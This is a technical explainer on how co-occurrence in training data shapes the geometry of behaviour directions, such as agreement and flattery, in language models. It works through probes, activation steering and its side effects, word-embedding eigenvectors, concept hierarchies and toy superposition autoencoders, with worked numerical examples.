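# Why behaviours might be geometrically separable in neural network representations: co-occurrence in training and partial entanglement

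## The claim, and what it means for behaviours to be separable

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, show behaviours such as agreeing with a user, flattering them, refusing a request and admitting uncertainty. Many of these behaviours correspond to directions in the space of numbers that a network computes while it processes text. Adding a direction to those numbers can strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it can weaken the behaviour. Different behaviours usually have different directions, but the directions often overlap, and a change along one of them often has unintended effects on other behaviours.

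A common explanation is that when patterns occur together in the training data, the model learns to represent them in partly the same way and represents their differences separately. On this account, the directions for agreement and flattery are partly similar because people who flatter also tend to agree, and partly different because many people agree without flattering. The explanation is plausible, but it is easy to state so loosely that no result could contradict it, so a more precise version needs some defined terms.

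### Activations, directions and cosines

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates a token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often more than a thousand in current models (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

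In two dimensions, a direction is an arrow such as (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) has a dot product of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 with this direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions, and that an activation's extent along a direction gives the strength of that feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is represented this way, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The argument about behaviours requires only the weak version.

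The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The cosine between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. In high-dimensional spaces, unlike on a flat page, two random directions are usually close to a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions, their typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues recount how this observation weakened earlier claims that right angles between concepts revealed something about their meaning.

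### From labelled examples to a steered model

Suppose that agreement adds (1, 0) to an activation and flattery adds (0.6, 0.8). Four kinds of reply then give four activations.

| Reply | Activation | Agreement probe: (1, −0.75) | Flattery probe: (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Flatters only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Does both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |

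A researcher who sees only the activations and the labels can recover the flattery direction by comparing averages. The replies with flattery average (1.1, 0.8), the replies without it average (0.5, 0), and the difference is (0.6, 0.8). This is the difference in means. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write it as

w = (average of h over examples with the behaviour) − (average of h over examples without it),

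where h is an activation and w the behaviour direction. The labelled examples form the contrast set, and their composition matters a great deal. If the set held only the first and last rows of the table, the difference in means would be (1.6, 0.8) for flattery and (1.6, 0.8) for agreement as well. Two behaviours would appear to have one direction because of the way somebody chose the examples.

A probe uses the same labels to read a property off activations. It is a simple classifier, usually a dot product with a fixed vector followed by a threshold. The last two columns of the table show probes that sort every reply correctly with a threshold of 0.5. The agreement probe tilts about 37 degrees away from the agreement direction, (1, 0), to cancel flattery's contribution. Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe this effect in *The Geometry of Truth* for probes fitted with logistic regression, a standard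 method. When a second feature overlaps with the first and varies independently of it, logistic regression tilts the vector to reduce interference, which is the contribution of one feature to the readout of another. The difference in means keeps the original direction because the second feature averages out.

Steering uses the direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with

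h' = h + a·w,

where the number a sets the strength. Start from the reply that only agrees, (1, 0), and add the flattery direction with a = 1: the result is (1.6, 0.8), the activation of a reply that does both. With a = 0.5 the activation stops halfway, at (1.3, 0.4), and a negative a pushes away from flattery. Laboratories vary the recipe. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, shrink w to length one, multiply it by a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and add it at every token of the prompt and the reply. They call the steered behaviour the source and any behaviour they measure a target. A change in a target other than the source is a cross-effect, or side effect.

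### Three senses of "separable"

Researchers use "separable" for at least three properties, none of which guarantees the next. Linear separability means that a flat boundary in activation space can divide examples of a behaviour from the rest, so a linear probe can detect it. Geometric separation means that the directions of two behaviours point different ways, as measured by the cosine between them. Causal separability means that an intervention can change one behaviour without changing the others.

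Probes can succeed without much geometric separation. Both probes in the table sort the replies perfectly, yet the cosine between the two behaviour directions is 0.6. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the same point with the features "cat" and "happy". They distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which is used to recover the feature. For a clean readout, each feature's probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors may overlap with each other, and Garg and colleagues prove that in a large enough space they can all point in almost the same direction while linear probes still recover every feature to within a small error. But if all the vectors have length close to one and the readout is nearly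 exact, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. The probes in the table have length 1.25, and longer probes also magnify any noise in the activations.

Even when two behaviours have geometrically separate directions, steering one can change the other. Suppose agreement has direction (1, 0), flattery has the perpendicular direction (0, 1), and later layers produce an amount of flattery equal to the second number plus half the first. Adding 2 × (1, 0) raises agreement and also raises flattery by 1, although the cosine between the directions is zero. If agreement depends only on the first number, adding the flattery direction does not change it. As Ong and colleagues point out, cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry, because the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A.

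Overlapping directions don't make side effects certain either, because the outcome depends on what the rest of the network does with the activation. In the table's example, adding (1, 0) raises the measured flattery by 0.6 if later layers measure flattery along the flattery direction itself, but leaves it unchanged if they use the probe vector (0, 1.25). The angle between the directions is the same in both cases. Braun calls non-perpendicular directions entangled and holds that a change along one must change the other feature too, which is right in the first case but not the second.

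Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between how a representation forms and how the model uses it. A probe shows that information is linearly present, but only an intervention can show that the model relies on it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that separate subspaces do not establish independent mechanisms, and that one has to compare outputs before and after an intervention. Vennemeyer and colleagues ran steering tests for the same reason, and report that agreement and praise can be steered separately.

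*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states an exact condition for steering without side effects, called causal selectivity, under which moving an activation along the direction for one attribute does not change the probability of any other attribute that is "causally separable" from it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that, in this theoretical literature, two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with a word's language and the gender it refers to. This report uses the term for a property of a particular model under a particular intervention, rather than of the concepts themselves, so two behaviours can be causally separable in the literature's sense but not in the report's.

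Partial entanglement lies between full separation and a single common direction. It occurs where two behaviours have distinguishable representations, but those representations share a component or changing one behaviour affects the other.

### Why a behaviour is harder to pin down than a word

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) defines the co-occurrence probability of two tokens as how frequently they appear within a shared window of text, which a computer can tally. Behaviours are harder to count because they extend over many tokens and often depend on facts outside the reply. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues count agreement as genuine when the model repeats a user's correct claim, and as sycophantic when it repeats a false one although it reliably gives the right answer to a neutral question. The reply "yes, I think so too" could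 be either, depending on whether the user got a sum right.

Praise has no such outside standard. Calling someone brilliant for working out 18 − 12 is excessive if the person is a mathematics professor and perhaps sincere if the person is five. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore introduced the users in their examples as professors and treated all the praise as sycophantic. That is sensible for a controlled dataset, but the resulting direction represents flattery as they defined it. Other concepts also vary with the definition a study uses. Lee and colleagues give the example of "gender", which in one study meant the change from "king" to "queen" and in another meant bias in sentences about nurses.

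A behaviour direction therefore depends on several decisions. Researchers have to choose which token's activation will represent the whole reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues use the last token because sycophancy is a property of the entire response. Researchers also have to define the behaviour for measurement, and that definition may not match the one in the contrast set. Ong and colleagues derive directions from prompts that express or suppress a behaviour, then have a second language model score the steered replies against a written rubric. If a rubric for flattery counts "you are absolutely right" as flattery, part of any link between flattery and agreement comes from the rubric. For such reasons, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation can be tested only once it specifies the model, the layer, the feature, the dataset, and whether it concerns formation or use.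 A claim that two behaviours are separable needs the same details.

### The argument as a chain

With these terms the explanation breaks into three links, and each could fail while the others hold.

**Patterns that co-occur in training come to share a component.** Training adjusts a network to predict the next token. If agreement and flattery tend to appear in the same contexts, they carry similar information about what comes next, and one component can serve both predictions. A latent factor, meaning an underlying variable such as a deferential speaker, may make both more likely. We can write the agreement direction as s + u and the flattery direction as s + v, where s is the shared component, u and v have length 1, and all three are mutually perpendicular. The cosine between the two directions is then |s|² / (|s|² + 1), which is 0.2 if s has length 0.5, 0.5 if it has length 1, and 0.8 if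 it has length 2.

The idea comes from the distributional hypothesis, which Braun traces to Zellig Harris in 1954 and which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* (2025) extends it from words to the truth of whole statements, on the grounds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so representing truth would help a model predict text. For behaviours, the idea predicts that pairs which co-occur more often than chance have higher cosines, and that retraining a model on text where two behaviours co-occur more often turns their directions towards each other. The second prediction is the better test, because behaviours that co-occur also tend to be similar in meaning and in how people label them, which could also explain higher cosines. Lee and colleagues list it as an open question whether co-occurrence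 causes linear representations or merely accompanies them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that derivations of geometry from co-occurrence typically concern simplified models, so theory does not settle the question for large models either.

**Passages that contain one pattern without the other give each pattern its own component.** If every flattering passage also agreed and every agreeing passage also flattered, nothing in the text would distinguish the two. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can disentangle two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which they differ make it possible in theory. The link thus predicts that u and v appear only when the training text contains agreement without flattery, or the reverse, and when the difference helps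 to predict what follows. Removing those passages should then make the separate components shrink or vanish. In practice, though, a few exceptions in billions of passages might leave no usable trace in a trained network.

**Limited capacity and incomplete data leave the two behaviours overlapping.** A network has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions must overlap (researchers call this superposition), and the passages that would separate two behaviours are often rare. This account predicts that the behaviours have distinguishable directions with cosines away from zero, and that steering along them has side effects. Overlap caused by crowding should shrink as a network gets wider, while overlap caused by a latent factor should persist at any width, because the shared component is useful for prediction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026)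 also distinguishes arrangements that reflect which features are active together from arrangements that the task imposes even on uncorrelated inputs. An overlap between two behaviours therefore does not by itself show that they co-occurred in training.

Side effects are similarly ambiguous. A model trained on text where compliments often follow agreement may learn, in its later layers, to make compliments more likely whenever agreement is present. This is what happens in the example with perpendicular directions, where co-occurrence has linked the two behaviours through those later layers even though their directions don't overlap.

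## The mathematics that turns co-occurrence counts into angles

Researchers have proved that co-occurring patterns come to share a component in one simple kind of model, the word embedding. A word embedding gives each word one vector, which stays the same in every sentence, and learns these vectors only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The best-known example is word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, which turns the vectors of frequently co-occurring words towards each other and pushes the vectors of unrelated words apart. Researchers can now calculate the resulting angles directly from the co-occurrence counts.

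### From counts to associations

Let P_ij be the co-occurrence probability of words i and j, as a share of all pairs in the text, and P_i the overall share of word i. If the two words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The association matrix M has a row and a column for every word, and its entries measure the departure from independence:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)).

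The numerator is the actual co-occurrence frequency minus the chance frequency, and the denominator is the average of the two. Dividing both by P_i·P_j gives M_ij = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r = P_ij / (P_i·P_j), so M_ij depends only on the ratio r. For a pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance, M_ij = 2 × 2/4 = 1.0.

| Ratio to chance, r | Association, M | log r |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
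| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |

The last column is pointwise mutual information, a long-established measure of how strongly two words are associated. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* relates the columns by log r = M + M³/12 + M⁵/80 + …, which has no squared term, so M and log r stay close for moderate ratios. They diverge at the extremes because M always lies between −2 and 2, while log r falls to minus infinity for a pair that never occurs. M is easier to fit, and embeddings fitted directly to log r by least squares perform poorly.

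### Why embeddings learn the leading eigenvectors

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's training objective with a polynomial that closely matches it while the vectors are short. The simplified algorithm trained and performed much like the original, and it has an exact solution. In its most basic form, it fits the word vectors so that their dot products reproduce the association matrix M, by minimising the sum of (w_i·w_j − M_ij)² over all pairs of words.

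A vocabulary of 25,000 words has more than 300 million pairs, and the vectors may have only a thousand dimensions, so the fit is normally inexact. The best compromise uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the list grows or shrinks. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best fit in d dimensions takes the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues and gives word i the coordinates

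w_i,k = √λ_k · φ_k(i),

where φ_k(i) is the entry for word i in the k-th eigenvector and λ_k is its eigenvalue.

Take four words: bird, fish, flower and tree. Let each word's association with itself be 1.5 (seven times chance). Let the associations of bird with fish and of flower with tree be 1.0, and all the others 0. The eigenvalues are then 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. An eigenvector that weights both members of a pair equally has eigenvalue 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, and one that gives them opposite weights has eigenvalue 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The formula gives these vectors:

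| Word | Animals (λ = 2.5) | Plants (λ = 2.5) | Bird against fish (λ = 0.5) | Flower against tree (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1.12 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fish | 1.12 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| flower | 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| tree | 0 | 1.12 | 0 | −0.5 |

The dot product of bird and fish is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.0, as the matrix requires. Each vector has squared length 1.5, so their cosine is 1.0/1.5 = 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees. Bird and flower are at right angles. A model with only two dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2.5. Bird and fish then have exactly the same vector, because the model stores what partners share before it stores what distinguishes them. Crowding doesn't explain the cosine of 0.67, because four dimensions are enough for four words and adding more would not change the cosine.

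Training also proceeds in steps. Karkada and colleagues found that the model learns perpendicular subspaces one at a time.

Real counts are more complicated because roughly half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia association matrix are negative. The full word2vec algorithm gives each word a second vector for its role as context, which lets the model store the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues too, but the angles between word vectors then no longer follow M exactly. If two words co-occur three times as often as chance, while each occurs near itself only at the chance rate, their vectors coincide in the one-vector version but are perpendicular in the two-vector version with two dimensions. This is because each word is associated with the other but not with itself, so their rows in the matrix are nonzero in different columns. The angle therefore depends on all of the words' associations,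 not just on how often the two co-occur.

### How the months come to lie on a circle

In English Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mainly on the interval between them. January and March have about the same association as June and August. This property, called translation symmetry, is enough to determine the geometry. To see why, let each of the four seasons have an association of 1.5 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. The largest eigenvalue, 2.5, belongs to a constant eigenvector, which gives all four seasons a shared component. The next two eigenvectors, both with eigenvalue 1.5, set winter against summer and spring against autumn. They put the seasons at (0.87, 0), (0, 0.87), (−0.87, 0) and (0, −0.87), four equally spaced points on a circle. The last eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.5, raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn.

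The calculation for twelve months has the same form. If associations depend only on the interval around a cycle, sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of the matrix. The slowest sine and cosine complete one cycle per year and have equal eigenvalues, so plotting the months along these two eigenvectors gives a circle. Associations between months fall off roughly exponentially with the interval, which gives slow waves larger eigenvalues than fast ones. In a three-dimensional plot, the faster waves bend the circle into a saddle.

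*Symmetry in language statistics* compares these predictions with embeddings computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Both contain the predicted circle of months. In the word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle because of its other meaning, but in Gemma a prompt that identifies the word as a month removes most of the distortion. Historical years follow an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's heavy coverage of those years breaks the symmetry in the co-occurrence counts.

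### Removing the months' co-occurrences

Direct co-occurrence alone does not explain the circle of months. The same study summarises one of its tests as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the counts and left the text unchanged. They set the frequency of every month–month pair to its chance value, which turns those 144 entries of M into zeros, and kept the months' associations with all other words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The dot products between months came close to the associations that the edit had erased.

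Other words restore the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the time of year affects entries throughout the matrix. Suppose two winter months and ten wintry words all have associations of 1, and we then set every entry among the two months to 0. The best one-dimensional embedding still gives the months a dot product of 0.75, or 0.96 with a hundred wintry words. The general proof relies on the same effect. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes a fixed number of entries, so its influence shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

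Two comparisons support this explanation over the idea that embeddings are robust in general. Adding ten highly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The reconstruction error also fell faster when seasonal words were added than when random words were. In a related 2020 test cited by the study, Chiang and colleagues deleted actual sentences, and word analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" survived.

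A speaker's deference could link two behaviours in the same way that the time of year links words. Suppose half of all speakers are deferential, and that agreement and flattery are each 50 per cent more common than average among them and 50 per cent less common among the rest. Suppose also that the two behaviours occur independently within each group. They would then occur together ½(1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25 times as often as chance predicts, which gives an association of ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22. If apologies and honorifics also vary with deference, they would add many more entries with the same pattern.

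For behaviours, this means that shared latent factors matter, and direct co-occurrence is only one sign of them. If someone deletes every training passage that contains both agreement and flattery, the two directions may still overlap, because the remaining text links each behaviour to the same kind of speaker. However, the month result holds at moderate dimension. A model with as many dimensions as words can store the edited entries as exceptions.

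### Hierarchies of concepts

Categories produce a different pattern of associations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied "is a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. They measured the distance between words in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of these relations, and found that the average association between two words falls off roughly exponentially with that distance.

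A small change to the four-word example illustrates their result. If the associations between animals and plants rise from 0 to 0.2, the eigenvalues become 2.9, 2.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The eigenvector for 2.9 is constant, the one for 2.1 separates animals from plants, and the remaining two separate bird from fish and flower from tree. A model with one dimension therefore stores only what all four words have in common. A second dimension adds the broad distinction between animals and plants, and the third and fourth add the finer ones.

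Nava and Wyart prove this coarse-to-fine order for regular binary trees in which association is positive and decreases with distance. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors can either treat the branches alike or give them opposite signs. The main split at a higher node has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a split further down. They then sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the predicted eigenvectors with word2vec embeddings and with Gemma 2B's output vectors, which convert the model's last activation into word probabilities. Both matched the prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. But shuffled labels are a fairly weak baseline, and the sample left out words with several senses.

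Park and colleagues had observed in language models that the vector from a general concept to a specific one, such as from animal to bird, is almost perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. They reasoned that a model should be able to change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same angles from vectors computed from their fitted association curve alone. A near-right angle between a general behaviour and a specific form of it would therefore be weak evidence that the model controls the two independently.

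### From word pairs to next-word prediction

Large language models predict the next token from everything before it, so the relevant counts link words to whole contexts. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts from a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrix, whose singular value decomposition serves the same purpose as the eigenvectors of M. It breaks the matrix into patterns, each with a weight for every word, a weight for every context and a singular value that measures the pattern's strength. After long training, the word vectors approach the direction given by the word weights, each multiplied by the square root of its pattern's singular value. The context vectors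 do the same with the context weights.

Suppose that, for the same four words, four contexts allow either animal, four allow either plant, and each word also has one context that allows only that word. The pattern that separates animals from plants has singular value 3, while the patterns that separate bird from fish and flower from tree have singular value 1. Bird and fish have cosine 0.2, while bird and flower have cosine −0.6. Without the four single-word contexts, the singular values of 1 become 0, and bird and fish have identical vectors. The shared contexts give bird and fish a common component, and the contexts that allow one without the other create a separate component that distinguishes them.

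Patterns with larger singular values also emerge earlier in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, when training starts from small vectors, the time a pattern takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example, the difference between animals and plants takes a third as long to emerge as the difference between bird and fish. They observed a similar order in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It learned broad categories such as animals and plants within 20 passes through the data, and finer properties such as living in water between passes 40 and 200.

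This matrix depends on how many different contexts a word follows, not on how often it follows each one, because one occurrence is enough to produce a 1. A few passages with flattery but no agreement would therefore create a separate component in principle, but it would be weak, and the model would learn it late, or possibly not at all if training stops early.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model must have at least as many dimensions as words, but language models have fewer. The analysis also lets each context have whatever vector is best, although a real network has to compute that vector from the words. The proof about learning order uses squared error instead of the usual language-model loss. In simplified collections of children's stories and Wikipedia text, the individual patterns were often hard to interpret. Recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or months,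 emerged only from combinations of five to seven patterns. Likewise, a behaviour need not correspond to a single pattern.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) tests this with a model trained on artificial text with 48 token types, in which the three preceding tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. The model saw no labels for the groups of synonyms built into the text, but the distances between its token vectors correlated strongly with the differences between the tokens' context distributions. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up close together, whether or not they occur next to each other.

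### Why concepts become directions

The results so far concern the positions of words, but a behaviour direction is a difference between positions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why a concept such as gender should correspond to the same difference across many words. It treats each word as a combination of hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

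The model scores a next word y after a context x by the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the context's vector and g(y) is the word's output vector. The log odds between two words are then f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". Then g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) have the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of them.

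The odds are equal in every context when the concepts are independent, but real contexts often favour one gender. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. When a context determines gender, words of the wrong gender should have probability zero, which the model can approach only by making some dot products ever larger. They prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that as gradient descent does this, it turns the gender differences of all word pairs towards a single direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97.

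The theory also gives a reason for partial entanglement. A word with the first two of three concepts present and the third absent can be written as 110. If contexts always determine the first two concepts together, the step from 100 to 110 is parallel to the step from 101 to 111 but not to the one from 000 to 010. The direction for the second concept then depends on whether the first is present. Jiang and colleagues removed this dependence by adding contexts that determine the concepts in other combinations, and found that not every combination was necessary. Flattery might similarly have one direction among replies that agree and another among replies that do not, if contexts in the training text rarely determine flattery and agreement separately.

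Their results also show that correlation between two concepts is not always enough to produce a large cosine between the concepts' directions. They prove that, under certain conditions, concepts with no chain of dependence between them have perpendicular directions. But in simulations with enough dimensions, dependent concepts also had nearly perpendicular directions. Those dependences were moderate, because every conditional probability was between 0.3 and 0.7. In Meta's language model LLaMA-2, directions for different word-level concepts, such as verb forms and translations between languages, were also almost perpendicular.

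### Contexts that never repeat

The context-by-word matrix connects two contexts through the next words they share. Long contexts are almost always unique, so each occurs with only one next word and most of these connections disappear. If the data are also balanced, the theory of neural collapse predicts that a fully trained network will place contexts with different next words equally far apart, whatever their meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis tested whether meaning has any effect on the representations under these conditions in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026).

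In their simplest artificial language, each input names a variety of colour and shape, such as dark red and small circle, along with a unique number. The correct output is one of eight labels, such as red circle. Under the training objective, no two labels have anything in common. Early in training, transformers nevertheless placed red circles closer to red squares than to blue squares. In some models, the correlation between this structure and the pattern expected from shared attributes was close to 1. The structure then faded, and after 10,000 passes through the data the larger models were approaching equal spacing. Results were similar for two other, more complex languages, although the narrowest models kept more of the early structure in the one with nested grammar.

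The likely cause is that related inputs share tokens. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model that only adds token vectors and rescales the sum to length one. They prove that, under suitable starting conditions, the first training step moves the model towards the geometry of shared attributes, although the best final solution has equal spacing. Overlap can therefore arise without shared next words. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so their training may stop well before the structure fades. However, the experiments did not test training on fresh data.

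Work on full-sized models measures how much simple counts can explain. In each layer, attention combines information from earlier tokens, using weights that depend on the context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* replaces those weights with their averages for each pair of token types and predicts the average activation of the 1,000 most common types at every layer. The table gives the cosine between predicted and actual averages, after subtracting the mean of all types.

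| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention in the model | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Each token processed without context | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Co-occurrence predicts the averages well, but the token itself accounts for most of this. Adding the counts raises the figure for a token without context by only 0.03 to 0.04. Average attention adds more, but it has to be measured in the trained model.

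The same study followed Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout training. For about the first hundred steps, replacing attention with its corpus average for the most common tokens did not worsen the model's predictions, even though those predictions were improving rapidly. The averaged version ignores word order. Its predictions then diverged from the real model's, most sharply around steps 1,000 to 2,000, when models start to copy and continue patterns from earlier in the text. Corpus averages therefore describe the model's use of context well early in training, but much less well later. Sycophancy often depends on the kind of context that these averages leave out.

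### From words to behaviours

These theorems concern words, contexts and concepts that a single next word can express, not behaviours, and they are proved for models simple enough to solve. An association matrix has no row for a behaviour such as flattery. A researcher could label passages and count how often flattery and agreement occur together, but no theorem shows that a language model factorises the resulting table. Chat models are also trained further on human preferences, with an objective other than predicting the next word of existing text.

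The cosine between two behaviour directions also depends on the contrast set, so even an exact analogy would not determine it. In the original four-word example, the directions for bird and fish have cosine 0.82 when measured against the average of the two plants, because both contain the step from plants to animals. When the same word vectors are measured against the average of the two animals, the cosine is −1, because only the difference between bird and fish remains. Agreement and flattery could likewise appear closely aligned when the contrast set compares them with neutral replies, and much less aligned when every example comes from a deferential speaker.

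## Small networks trained on correlated features

Word embeddings are trained so that their dot products match the associations between words, which directly encourages overlap. Most networks don't have this requirement, and if a network only has to store features and read them back, overlap seems harmful because each active feature interferes with reading others. Experiments on small networks, where researchers control the training data completely, show when training produces overlap despite this interference and when overlap improves the network's output.

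### Signal, interference and bias

Most of these experiments use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from that list. The input consists of d features, such as whether each of d words appears in a passage. The network gives feature i a direction w_i in a space of m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. It multiplies each direction by its feature's value, f_i, and adds the results to get the compressed list. It then reads each feature back with a dot product:

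reconstruction of f_i = ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i ),

where the sum runs over all features j other than i. The term |w_i|² f_i is the signal, which comes from the feature itself. The sum is the interference, which comes from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w_i. The bias b_i is a constant that the network learns, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

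*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* defines a set of features as in superposition if each overlaps with at least one other, yet some decoder (a procedure for reading the compressed list) can still recover them all to within a chosen tolerance. If a network merges two features so completely that no decoder can separate them, it loses information and the definition does not apply.

A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works through the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. When only one feature is active, its output is 1 and the other's is −1, which ReLU changes to 0. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. The average squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores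 one feature and always outputs 0 for the other. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

This saving depends on the features rarely occurring together. If they always occurred together, the network would decode every occurrence incorrectly, and the error would be 2p. The saving also depends on the ReLU, because a linear decoder can account for at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

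### Overlap as noise

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made this kind of experiment well known with *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained autoencoders on artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With 20 features in five dimensions and every feature always active, the network stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Five equally important sparse features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, and other networks produced triangles and tetrahedra.

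All these shapes keep features well apart, so Elhage and colleagues described interference as noise that comes with storing more features and that the ReLU and a negative bias partly filter out. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since made part of this account rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error that are tight when features are very sparse.

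Crowding alone requires little overlap in a large space. Shi and colleagues explain that for d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs must sum to at least d(d − m)/m. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum gives a typical cosine of about 0.016, no more than between random directions. A cosine of 0.5 between two behaviours is far above that. However, the minimum only limits the average overlap, and a network can reach it with a few large overlaps and many right angles, as it does when it arranges features in opposite pairs.

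Which features share space depends on how they co-occur. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested correlated pairs of features, which were always active together but varied independently in size, and, in separate experiments, anticorrelated pairs, which were never active together. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network placed correlated partners at right angles and anticorrelated partners in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was too little room to keep partners at right angles, so the network placed them side by side.

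Correlated features ended up close together only when the network could not keep them at right angles, so co-occurrence does not always bring features together. The sizes of the two features in a pair varied independently, so any overlap would have distorted the network's reading of both whenever the pair was active. Features that never occur together can overlap without this problem. If correlated features must overlap, similar directions are better than opposite ones, which would make them cancel.

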